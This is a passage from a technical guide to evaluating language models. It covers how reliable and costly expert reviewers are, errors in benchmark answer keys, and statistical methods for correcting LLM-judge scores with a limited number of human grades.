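- **Doubtful items:** how many had more than one defensible verdict, and how the tester handled them.

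In an invented entry for coding, three programmers grade 200 answers and, by majority vote, pass 140 and fail 60. The judge agrees with them on 84.5% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.60, which many testers would accept. It passes 133 of the 140 good answers, a sensitivity of 95% (interval 90% to 98%), but rejects only 36 of the 60 bad ones, a specificity of 60% (interval 47% to 71%). The judge's verdicts would therefore give a coding score of 78.5%, compared with 70% from the programmers. If the sample contained only ten bad answers and the judge caught six, the interval for its specificity would be 31% to 83%, too wide to tell a useful judge from one that misses most bad answers.

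## How reliable expert reviewers are and what they cost

The invented coding report above treats the majority verdict of three programmers as correct. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the programmers know, how often they agree, and how many the tester can afford.

### What makes a reviewer an expert

A reviewer can be an expert on one answer and a layperson on the next, depending on the subject. A tax lawyer can grade an answer about inheritance tax but may know no more than most people about chemotherapy. Experts in the same subject also differ in experience. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two groups of physicians grade the same answers. Most of the 90 physicians in one group were residents, who are still in training, while all 45 in the other were attending physicians or more senior.

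The MT-Bench researchers called their 58 graders experts because they were mostly graduate students and more skilled than average crowd workers. But the graders received questions at random, so a chemist might have graded a short story or a Python program. Their 81% agreement therefore shows how often educated people agree across many subjects. Specialists grading only their own subject might agree more or less often.

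Experts can have three different jobs in an evaluation:

- **Writing items and rubrics:** deciding what to ask and what a good answer must contain. This happens once per item.
- **Grading answers:** applying the rubric, or choosing between two answers. This happens again for every model.
- **Settling disputes:** deciding what to do when graders disagree, or when someone suspects that the answer key is wrong.

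It helps to give these jobs to different people, because someone who wrote a wrong answer key will probably make the same mistake when grading. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can choose what a given character would do, used a separate team of four experts to check 176 of its multiple-choice questions. Three experts answered each question without seeing the key. All three matched it on 157 questions, and two matched it on the other 19. The fourth expert then reviewed those 19 and confirmed the key every time. The blind answers are stronger evidence than this review, because the fourth expert knew the keyed answer.

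### Reviewers who see a judge's reasoning

MT-Bench graders who had disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases after seeing its judgment. Nobody established which verdict was right, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-4 corrected the graders' mistakes and how often it unduly influenced them.

The procedure also pushed graders only toward GPT-4's answer. Those who already agreed with GPT-4 never saw an argument for the other answer, so anyone who had made the same mistake had no reason to reconsider.

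A tester could measure undue influence with items whose correct answers are known. The judge would write an argument for each possible verdict, and each reviewer would see one of these arguments, chosen at random. Suppose 34% of mistaken reviewers switch after reading an argument for the right answer. If only 5% of correct reviewers switch after reading an argument for the wrong answer, the explanations mostly correct mistakes. If 30% of them switch, the explanations mostly persuade reviewers regardless of whether the argument is right.

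Without such a test, reviewers' first votes are the safer standard for checking a judge. Suppose a judge and its reviewers agree on 85% of comparisons, and the reviewers then switch to the judge's choice in 34% of the comparisons where they disagreed. Agreement rises to about 90%, although the judge has not improved. Testers can show reviewers the judge's reasoning if they record the first votes beforehand and report both the first and revised votes.

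### Three large expert evaluations

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on conversations about health. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, professionals compare models' work with work by people in their own occupation. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) covers business decisions in Europe.

| Evaluation | Experts | What they graded | Agreement between experts | Automatic grader's agreement with experts |
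|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Macro F1 of 0.67 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | A model's work against a person's | 71% | 66% |
| EuroExec | 47 business specialists | Six models' answers to a question | Kendall's τ of 0.34 | 0.47 |

These measures have different scales, but in all three evaluations the experts' agreement is about a third to two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

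### HealthBench and its successors

The physicians who contributed to HealthBench came from 60 countries and had 26 kinds of medical training, according to *TheraAgent* (2026). They wrote criteria for each conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each one. The answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

To check this grader, OpenAI had 186 of the physicians make 60,896 decisions of the same kind. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion. Exactly two physicians graded about 94% of these combinations, so most disagreements had no majority to use as the standard.

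Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Random grading that passes the correct share of answers scores 0.5. When two graders pass the same share of answers, kappa equals twice the macro F1 minus 1. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.672 for physicians compared with other physicians, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698, so both agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another.

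But the two graders can give different scores. With Gemma as grader, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points higher on a hard subset. On a subset that uses only the criteria several physicians had agreed on, it scored 6.4 points lower. Some of these differences may come from how the two teams ran the model. Still, *MeditronFO* sensibly compares models only under the same grader.

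Agreement also depends on the topic. Across HealthBench's themes, macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, or a kappa of roughly 0.14 to 0.46. In the themes with the lowest agreement, one physician's verdict is a weak predictor of another's.

*ClinConsensus* applied HealthBench's method to Chinese medical cases and compared its two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. Its judge's agreement with physicians had a macro F1 of 0.826, far higher than that of the graders on HealthBench, though the criteria may have been easier to check.

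OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, its successor to HealthBench, in 2026. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' professional questions, each with a physician-written rubric (*InclusionMed*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians' answers scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians.

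Physicians' answers therefore earned less than half the available points on rubrics that physicians had written. The answers may have left out important things, or the rubrics may reward details that most physicians wouldn't think worth writing down. A panel of physicians could help settle this by comparing the answers without the rubrics.

### GDPval

The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. They recruited additional professionals from the same occupations to grade the work. A grader read the task and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they worked on a task.

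The agreement rate gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so it isn't directly comparable with MT-Bench's. Two graders with the same mix of verdicts would score at least 50% on this measure by chance. The experts' 71% is therefore at most about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

A second review of some verdicts also showed how uncertain a single review is. The researchers took tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's and asked other experts how bad the failures were. In about 23% of their ratings, these experts said GPT-5's work was better. They rated only about 3% of the failures as catastrophic (for example, a dangerously wrong diagnosis).

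GDPval's automatic grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models. The lower agreement may be due to self-preference. GDPval also excluded 12 of the 220 published tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, for example when a task required internet access.

The human graders may not have been completely blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert with a favourite model could have recognised its work from these signs.

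### EuroExec

Arnal and colleagues selected 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management through CVs and interviews. The specialists wrote 413 questions based on real cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two specialists independently graded each answer. They went through the checklist, scored five general qualities from 1 to 5, and ranked the six models' answers. Grading took each specialist about 5 hours per question.

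Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.34 means that two experts agreed on the order of 67% of pairs. They agreed more on the checklist (a correlation of 0.52) than on the general scores (0.29). The checklist's specific criteria seem to have reduced the influence of personal standards.

The LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a τ of 0.47 with an individual expert, compared with 0.34 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to the judge exaggerating the differences between models. Its gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 points, while the experts' was 1.1. They therefore reject the conclusion that the judge represents experts better than another expert does.

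This explanation is incomplete, because τ depends only on the order of the answers, and exaggerated scores can't raise it by themselves. The judge's rankings may have been less noisy than one person's. The judge may also have favoured the style of the stronger models and missed the cases where they gave bad advice. That could still produce a high τ, but it would make the judge least useful for finding a strong model's failures.

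The experts' disagreements had much less effect on the overall ranking of models. The 10 harshest and 10 most lenient graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, and only the top two were hard to separate using the harsh graders' scores.

EuroExec's headline comparison between people and models is less convincing, because each human answer came from the person who had written the question and checklist, so it covered almost everything on the checklist. An answer counted as a solution if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on the general qualities. Human answers to 33 of the questions passed 92.4% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, passed 56.9% of the time on the full set.

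The authors had also revised their questions or checklists, typically over about 30 attempts, until a small model's answers met no more than 60% of the checklist. This favours the human answers too. Graders who didn't know which answer was human ranked it first 74% of the time, which is better evidence because a ranking doesn't depend directly on the checklist.

### Errors in expert answer keys

Experts also make mistakes when they write test questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that developers often use to compare leading models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check the exam's questions, answers and worked solutions. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

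Not all of the nearly three quarters of items that were revised or left uncertain had wrong answers. Some revisions fixed an ambiguous question or a formatting error, and some items stayed uncertain because the reviewers lacked the right expertise or couldn't agree. But the errors had a large effect on scores. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

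Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and a third group chose or combined their proposals. The third group also saw evidence from leading models' attempts, so some of the gain could come from experts deferring to the models. The same concern applies to the MT-Bench graders.

Hard benchmarks are especially likely to contain wrong answer keys, because their designers often keep only the questions that models fail. Suppose 5 out of 100 draft questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 95. If the designers drop every question on which the model matches the key, they keep 19 questions with correct keys and nearly all 5 with wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

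Having authors write out a full solution can catch some of these errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians wrote benchmark questions. In several cases, an author corrected the answer after writing down the solution. Participants found further errors, some major, through discussions with each other. Authors also reviewed their questions again if no model had solved them.

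Models' answers can also help testers decide which keys to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged every multiple-choice question in its statistics exams where at most one model's answer matched the key, and a person then compared these questions with the original exam materials. The researchers found two wrong keys among the 25 in a high-school exam and no errors in two other exams. This method can't find a wrong key if the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

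Wrong keys also affect tests of LLM judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested their judges on 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges' 96.5% accuracy measures how well they compared answers with the key. Even a judge that did this perfectly would mark a correct answer wrong whenever the key was wrong.

### Why experts disagree

Experts may disagree because someone was careless, because the rubric or question was unclear, or because they have different professional views. These causes need different remedies.

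| Cause | More reviewers | Training or a clearer rubric | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Helps if the mistakes are independent | Helps somewhat | Helps people notice what they missed |
| Unclear rubric or missing information | Helps very little | Helps most | Helps if someone then rewrites the rubric |
| Different professional views | Shows how opinion is divided | Helps little | Reveals the reasons, but may hide the division |

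If three reviewers each make a careless mistake on 10% of answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. The best way to measure carelessness is to give reviewers some of the same answers again later. HealthBench didn't do this, so nobody knows how consistent its physicians were. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice. On a borderline diagnosis, they agreed with their own earlier verdict only 53% of the time. The difficulty of the cases may explain this more than carelessness does, but averaging over several reviewers would help with both.

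A few bad graders don't explain the disagreement on HealthBench. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. Medical specialty also made little difference, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and more information wouldn't have resolved it. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, even if they couldn't answer the question themselves.

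This suggests that testers should look for missing context before they pay for more graders. However, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing every unclear prompt would probably still leave many disagreements.

Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in their verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 82% of the variation to individual cases and treat all of it as disagreement, but that share also includes real differences between answers, since some meet a criterion and others don't.

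The clearest evidence that experts hold different professional views comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 model answers on eight factors, using a shared rubric they had practised applying. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.09 and 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable level. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD.

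The psychiatrists' scores differed consistently. On some factors, one psychiatrist's average was up to 1.69 points higher than another's on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. An answer that immediately directs someone to a crisis line could reasonably get a high score from the first and a lower one from the second.

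The study shows that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement, though three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. HealthBench's physicians differed much less in overall strictness, perhaps because they judged whether an answer met a specific criterion, while the psychiatrists scored broad qualities.

A larger panel is better at finding the more common view in such a dispute, but it can't make either side correct. If 60% of a profession prefers one answer, a panel of three will have a majority for it 65% of the time, and a panel of nine 73% of the time. A tester should also report how many experts disagreed. Discussion can clear up misreadings, as it did for some of the researchers in TASTE, but a junior reviewer may simply defer to a senior one. Recording votes before and after discussion lets a tester check for this.

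### What reviews cost

The table compares the time and cost of one review in several studies. Dev and colleagues had administrative assistants grade student essays and research assistants grade biology answers, and neither group had expertise in its task. The crowd rates are calculated for workers who review at the same speed and earn $12 an hour, plus a platform fee.

| Reviewer and task | Time per review | Cost per review |
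|---|---|---|
| GDPval professional, one comparison | 109 minutes | $86 |
| EuroExec specialist, one answer | About 50 minutes | Paid by monthly stipend |
| RAND non-expert, one essay | 6.4 minutes | $6.38 |
| RAND non-expert, one biology answer | 5 minutes | $5.00 |
| The same two tasks at crowd rates | 5 to 6.4 minutes | $1.33 to $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 judge, either task | Less than a second | $0.003 to $0.004 |

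RAND found that its judge cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert graders. Grading 47 essays cost $300 with a person and $0.19 with GPT-4.1, a ratio of about 1,600. At crowd rates, the ratio is about 420 for essays and 400 for biology. RAND gives one of these crowd ratios as 726, which doesn't match its own prices.

The judge was also slightly more accurate than the non-experts on essays, and about equally accurate on biology. But the comparison assumes that expert grades already exist for checking the judge. A tester who has to pay for those grades first will save much less, at least until the judge has graded many answers.

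GDPval's figure of $86 is probably too low for experts. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated it from the median wage in each occupation, which works out at about $47 an hour, and noted that people with so much experience usually cost more. EuroExec based its stipends on early-career salaries in each specialist's country, so more senior reviewers would probably have cost more.

Crowd raters are much cheaper, but testers often need more of them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid an average of £9.95 an hour and collected 10 ratings for each sentiment sentence and 15 for each toxicity sentence, or about 15,000 ratings in total. Using many crowd raters makes sense when the question is how ordinary people perceive a sentence. When the question requires expertise, such as whether a drug dose is safe, one pharmacist is more reliable than fifteen crowd raters who don't know the answer.

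Recruitment and repeated review add to the cost. GDPval's experts had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Its 1,320 tasks went through an average of five human reviews each, or about 6,600 in total, before anyone used them to grade a model.

### A budget for eight categories

Suppose a tester evaluates one model on eight categories, with 100 answers in each and three experts reviewing each answer, for a total of 2,400 reviews. The budget below assumes that experts earn $100 an hour and need 15 minutes per review, and that each category has its own three experts, with a fourth to settle disputes on a quarter of the answers. It also includes time for experts to grade a tenth of their answers twice to check their consistency.

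| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and training 24 experts, 5 hours each | 120 | $12,000 |
| Writing 800 items and rubrics, 1 hour each | 800 | $80,000 |
| First reviews: 2,400 | 600 | $60,000 |
| Settling disputes on 200 answers | 50 | $5,000 |
| Repeat reviews: 240 | 60 | $6,000 |
| **Total for the first model** | **1,630** | **$163,000** |

The cost depends heavily on the time per review. At 5 minutes each, the 2,400 first reviews would cost $20,000. At GDPval's 109 minutes and $86 per review, they would cost about $206,000. An LLM judge at RAND's prices could grade all 800 answers once for about $3, though long answers and newer models could cost much more.

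Even with this budget, each category score would have a margin of error of up to about 10 points, because each category has only 100 answers. Using three experts makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't add any items. If experts in a category rarely disagree, the tester could get more precise scores by having one expert grade each of 300 answers, although this would mean writing three times as many items.

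The first two rows of the budget are mostly one-time costs, but the other three, $71,000 in total, recur for every new model because experts have to review each model's answers separately. Evaluating ten models would cost about $802,000, even if the same experts stayed throughout. A major update to a model, or a change in its settings, can also require a new round of reviews.

For GDPval's main results, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 over 220 tasks. If every comparison took as long as a grader's first one on a task, evaluating one more model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. The real cost would be lower, because graders could rank several pieces of work together and would already know some of the tasks.

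Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models to EuroExec will become impractical without repeating the whole study, because they will lose access to the original graders. Most graders' average scores were between 3.5 and 4.0, and the two best models were only 0.23 points apart, so a somewhat stricter panel could make a better model look worse. Testers can check whether a new panel is stricter by mixing some old answers into each new round. In the budget above, regrading ten old answers per category with three experts would add 240 reviews and $6,000.

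## Correcting judge scores with a limited number of human reviews

Most testers can't afford expert reviews of every answer from every new model, so they usually have an LLM judge grade most answers. If people also grade some of the same answers, the tester can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its scores. The corrected scores are still uncertain, and in some categories the human reviews alone would give a better estimate.

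### Undoing known errors

Suppose a model's true accuracy is θ, and the judge has a sensitivity of q₁ (for correct answers) and a specificity of q₀ (for wrong ones). The expected share of answers that the judge passes is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

This is the earlier formula for a judge's expected score, with q₁ in place of a and 1 − q₀ in place of b. Solving it for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

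Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of items in both writing and mathematics. The writing judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so the measured accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. The mathematics judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 but a specificity of only 0.6, so the measured accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 73%. The judges' errors produce the entire 15-point gap. The correction gives 0.48/0.80 for writing and 0.33/0.55 for mathematics, or 60% in both cases.

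The direction of the error depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the judge. A judge scores a model too high when θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. This threshold is 50% for the writing judge and 89% for the mathematics judge, so the mathematics judge scores all but the most accurate models too high.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. In Im's test of customer-service agents, GPT-4.1 mini passed almost every episode and had a J of about 0.06. An error of one point in its pass rate would therefore become an error of about 16 points in the corrected score.

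Testers can also try to correct a specific bias, such as a preference for long answers, without any human grades. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can make results worse. On a dataset where longer answers ranked higher, the method found 52% of the top two answers after correcting for length, down from 58%. Correcting for length helped on LLMBar, where length was unrelated to quality. Without human grades, a tester can't easily tell whether longer answers are actually better.

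### How uncertain the corrected score is

In practice, testers have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, which consists of answers graded by both people and the judge. If the judge grades n other answers, and the calibration set has m₁ correct and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

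The first term is the ordinary sampling error. The other two come from the calibration set, and they don't shrink when the judge grades more answers. Lee and colleagues also adjust these quantities slightly so the interval works better in small samples.

Suppose people grade 200 random answers in each category, of which 120 are correct and 80 are wrong, and the judge grades another 2,000. In mathematics, the raw score of 73% has a margin of error of 1.9 points, because the usual formula assumes that every verdict is right. The corrected score of 60% has a margin of 9.6 points. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin would be 8.9 points.

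The 200 human grades alone would have given a margin of 6.8 points, so in mathematics the tester would have been better off ignoring the judge. In writing, the corrected score has a margin of 5.9 points, only slightly better than with the human grades alone.

Lee and colleagues work out when this correction beats human review alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to help, however many answers the judge grades. If both are 90%, the correction helps only when the evaluated model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. On one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

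They also give an example in which about 200 calibration answers produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually favourable because the judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones. This implies that the tested model's accuracy is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the same judge passed half the answers, the formula implies that the tester would need about 880 calibration answers for an interval that narrow.

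Choosing the mix of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set can narrow the margin a little. A mathematics judge that often accepts wrong answers needs more wrong ones in its set. In the example, using 120 wrong and 80 correct answers instead of the reverse would reduce the margin from 9.6 to 9.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind to find a good split.

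A small calibration set can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena a hundred times, using a random 10% of the human-graded comparisons for calibration each time. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, correcting the judge's scores raised the share of completely correct rankings from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the share from 86% to 46%. When they used 40% of the comparisons for calibration, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

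### Reusing a calibration set

Calibration would need far fewer human reviews if a tester could measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result for every model. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how inaccurate the corrected scores can be when those rates differ.

When two models share a calibration, the corrected difference between them is (p_A − p_B)/J. The correction therefore enlarges the raw gap but never changes which model is ahead. If the judge scores the worse model higher, the correction widens that model's false lead.

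In Fiedler's test on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's calibration widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Gemma's estimated accuracy was 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 77%.

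The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Some of its "errors" on Gemma may therefore have been fair criticism of poor reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. The shared calibration still fails, but a judge that grades final answers might treat the two models more equally.

Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing a calibration. In biology, J clearly differed between the models. In mathematics, the difference could have been chance, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost equal. Passing this check is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration, especially when the models are close.

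Sharing a calibration across categories looks at least as risky. The table uses Fiedler's error rates for another judge, Gemma 4 31B, on Qwen's answers. The last two columns show the results if Qwen's true accuracy were 60% in every subject and the tester reused the mathematics calibration for all of them.

| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw score | Score corrected with the mathematics calibration |
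|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 91.9% | 75.2% | 65% | 60% |
| Biology | 97.5% | 55.3% | 76% | 77% |
| Law | 85.0% | 63.7% | 66% | 61% |
| Engineering | 51.2% | 91.5% | 34% | 14% |

In engineering, the judge rejected almost half of the correct answers, and applying the calibration from mathematics would make an already inaccurate score much less accurate. The same calibration appears to work in law only because the differences in sensitivity and specificity happen to cancel when accuracy is 60%. At Qwen's actual accuracy in law, about 31%, it would give an estimate of 39%.

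In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared automatic judges with people on question answering and found that the ranking of the judges changed with the model and the dataset. A tester should assume that each combination of model and category needs its own calibration until there is good evidence otherwise.

### Letting the judge grade everything and people grade a sample

If people have to review some of each model's answers anyway, there is a better way to use their grades. The correction above uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, but the share of answers graded correct, 120 of 200, is already a decent estimate of the model's accuracy.

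Prediction-powered inference uses this information. The judge grades everything, people grade a random part, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that part:

estimate = judge's score on the other answers − (judge's score on the reviewed answers − human score on the reviewed answers).

Suppose the judge passes 73% of 2,000 answers. On another 200 answers, graded by both the judge and people, the judge passes 75% and people pass 61%. The judge's pass rate is 14 points too high on the reviewed answers, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 is 73 − 14, or 59%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any number of human and judge grades. The tester doesn't need to know why the judge made its errors.

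If the judge is poor, its noise can make this estimate worse than the human score alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human score + λ × (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the reviewed answers).

With λ = 1, this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. For the mathematics judge it is about 0.6, which gives 61 + 0.6 × (73 − 75), or 59.8%. Fiedler points out that the weight approaches zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate falls back on the human grades instead of dividing by a very small J.

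The table compares the methods for the two judges, with 200 human reviews and 2,000 other answers in each category. Each score is the average expected over many samples.

| Method | Writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 58% ± 2.2 | 73% ± 1.9 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 60% ± 5.9 | 60% ± 9.6 |
| Human reviews alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 60% ± 4.9 | 60% ± 6.1 |
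| Prediction-powered, best λ | 60% ± 4.4 | 60% ± 5.5 |

The weighted estimate is the most precise unbiased method in both categories. It was also the most reliable in Fiedler's tests, though in biology it estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8. Those estimates all use the same random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration sample could explain the overestimate.

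Prediction-powered estimates need the reviewed answers to be representative of the rest. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the tester reuses an old calibration set in which 75% of the answers are correct. The judge's errors on that set cancel exactly, so the unweighted method leaves its score unchanged. If only half of the new answers are correct, the judge passes 60% of them, and the estimate is 10 points too high. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity would give 50%, if the judge's error rates hadn't changed. This correction is the better choice when fresh human reviews are impossible, but having humans review a random sample of the new answers is much safer.

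### How many human reviews a category needs

Kim treats this arrangement as a two-stage study. In the first stage, the judge rates all N answers. In the second, people review each answer with a known probability π. The study uses a doubly robust estimator, which predicts the human rating for every answer and then adds the prediction errors on the reviewed answers, each weighted by 1/π. If people review one answer in ten, each error counts ten times.

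This kind of estimator remains valid if either the prediction or the review probability is correct. Here the tester sets the review probability, so a bad judge can make the result less precise but can't bias it.

Kim's sample-size formula starts from n*, the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. If σ² is the variance of the human ratings and R² is the squared correlation between human ratings and those predicted from the judge's, the two designs are equally precise when

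σ²/n* = (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − R²)].

The first term in the brackets is the error that would remain if people had reviewed all N answers. The second is the penalty for relying on the judge for the rest. Since π = n/N, the number of human reviews needed is

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N).

With R² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, the tester needs 60/0.93, or about 65, human reviews to match 200. Adding more judge ratings can't reduce that number below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. The table gives the number of reviews needed to match 200 reviews, which give a margin of about 7 points for scores near 50%.

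| R² | With 500 judge ratings | With 2,000 judge ratings | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 59 | 44 | 40 |
| 0.63 (the writing judge) | 99 | 79 | 74 |
| 0.37 (the mathematics judge) | 148 | 131 | 126 |
| 0.10 | 188 | 182 | 180 |

Improving the judge saves far more human reviews than collecting more judge ratings does. With R² = 0.1, the judge saves hardly any reviews, even if its ratings are free.

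Kim also asks how to divide the reviews between two categories. Suppose each has 500 answers, with R² = 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching 200 human reviews overall takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first category and 61 from the second. The best review rate is proportional to √(1 − R²), so people should review the second category almost twice as often.

Dividing the reviews this way saves little. Reviewing both categories at the same rate would take about 102 reviews. In Kim's comparisons, uneven rates saved at most 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 in one category and 0.1 in the other. They saved about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

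This plan is also designed for the average over both categories, and reporting each category separately takes many more reviews. The 33 reviews in the first category are about as precise as 130 without a judge, and the 61 in the second are about as precise as 83. The margins of error would be roughly 9 and 11 points. Matching the precision of 200 reviews without a judge in each category would take 59 and 160 reviews by the same formula, or 219 in total. For separate scores, the number of reviews should be roughly proportional to 1 − R², which gives the difficult category a larger share than Kim's plan does.

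### The "twice the data" limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can reduce the number of human reviews needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The minimum in Kim's formula gives the same limit, but their proof covers every unbiased method in their setting.

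Their best-known theorem says when this factor can't exceed two. It applies under these conditions:

- The true verdict and the judge's verdict are both binary, such as pass or fail.
- The tester has true verdicts for a random sample of answers, and judge verdicts for those and any number of others.
- The estimator is unbiased and treats the verdicts as black boxes, without modelling how they depend on the prompt.
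- The judge's agreement rate with the true verdicts on this model's answers is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true score.

Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the effective number of human reviews. Dorner and colleagues interpret the last condition as describing a new model that is better at its task than the judge is at judging it.

A judge meets the last condition only if at least half of its rejections are mistakes. If a model is right on 90% of items, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time. A judge that meets the condition does no better, so it must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

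This gives a short proof for any judge with a positive J. For binary verdicts, ρ² equals J times a factor, which is the share of rejected answers that are wrong plus the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus 1. The first share is at most 0.5 and the second is at most 1, so the factor is at most 0.5. Since J is at most 1, ρ² is also at most 0.5.

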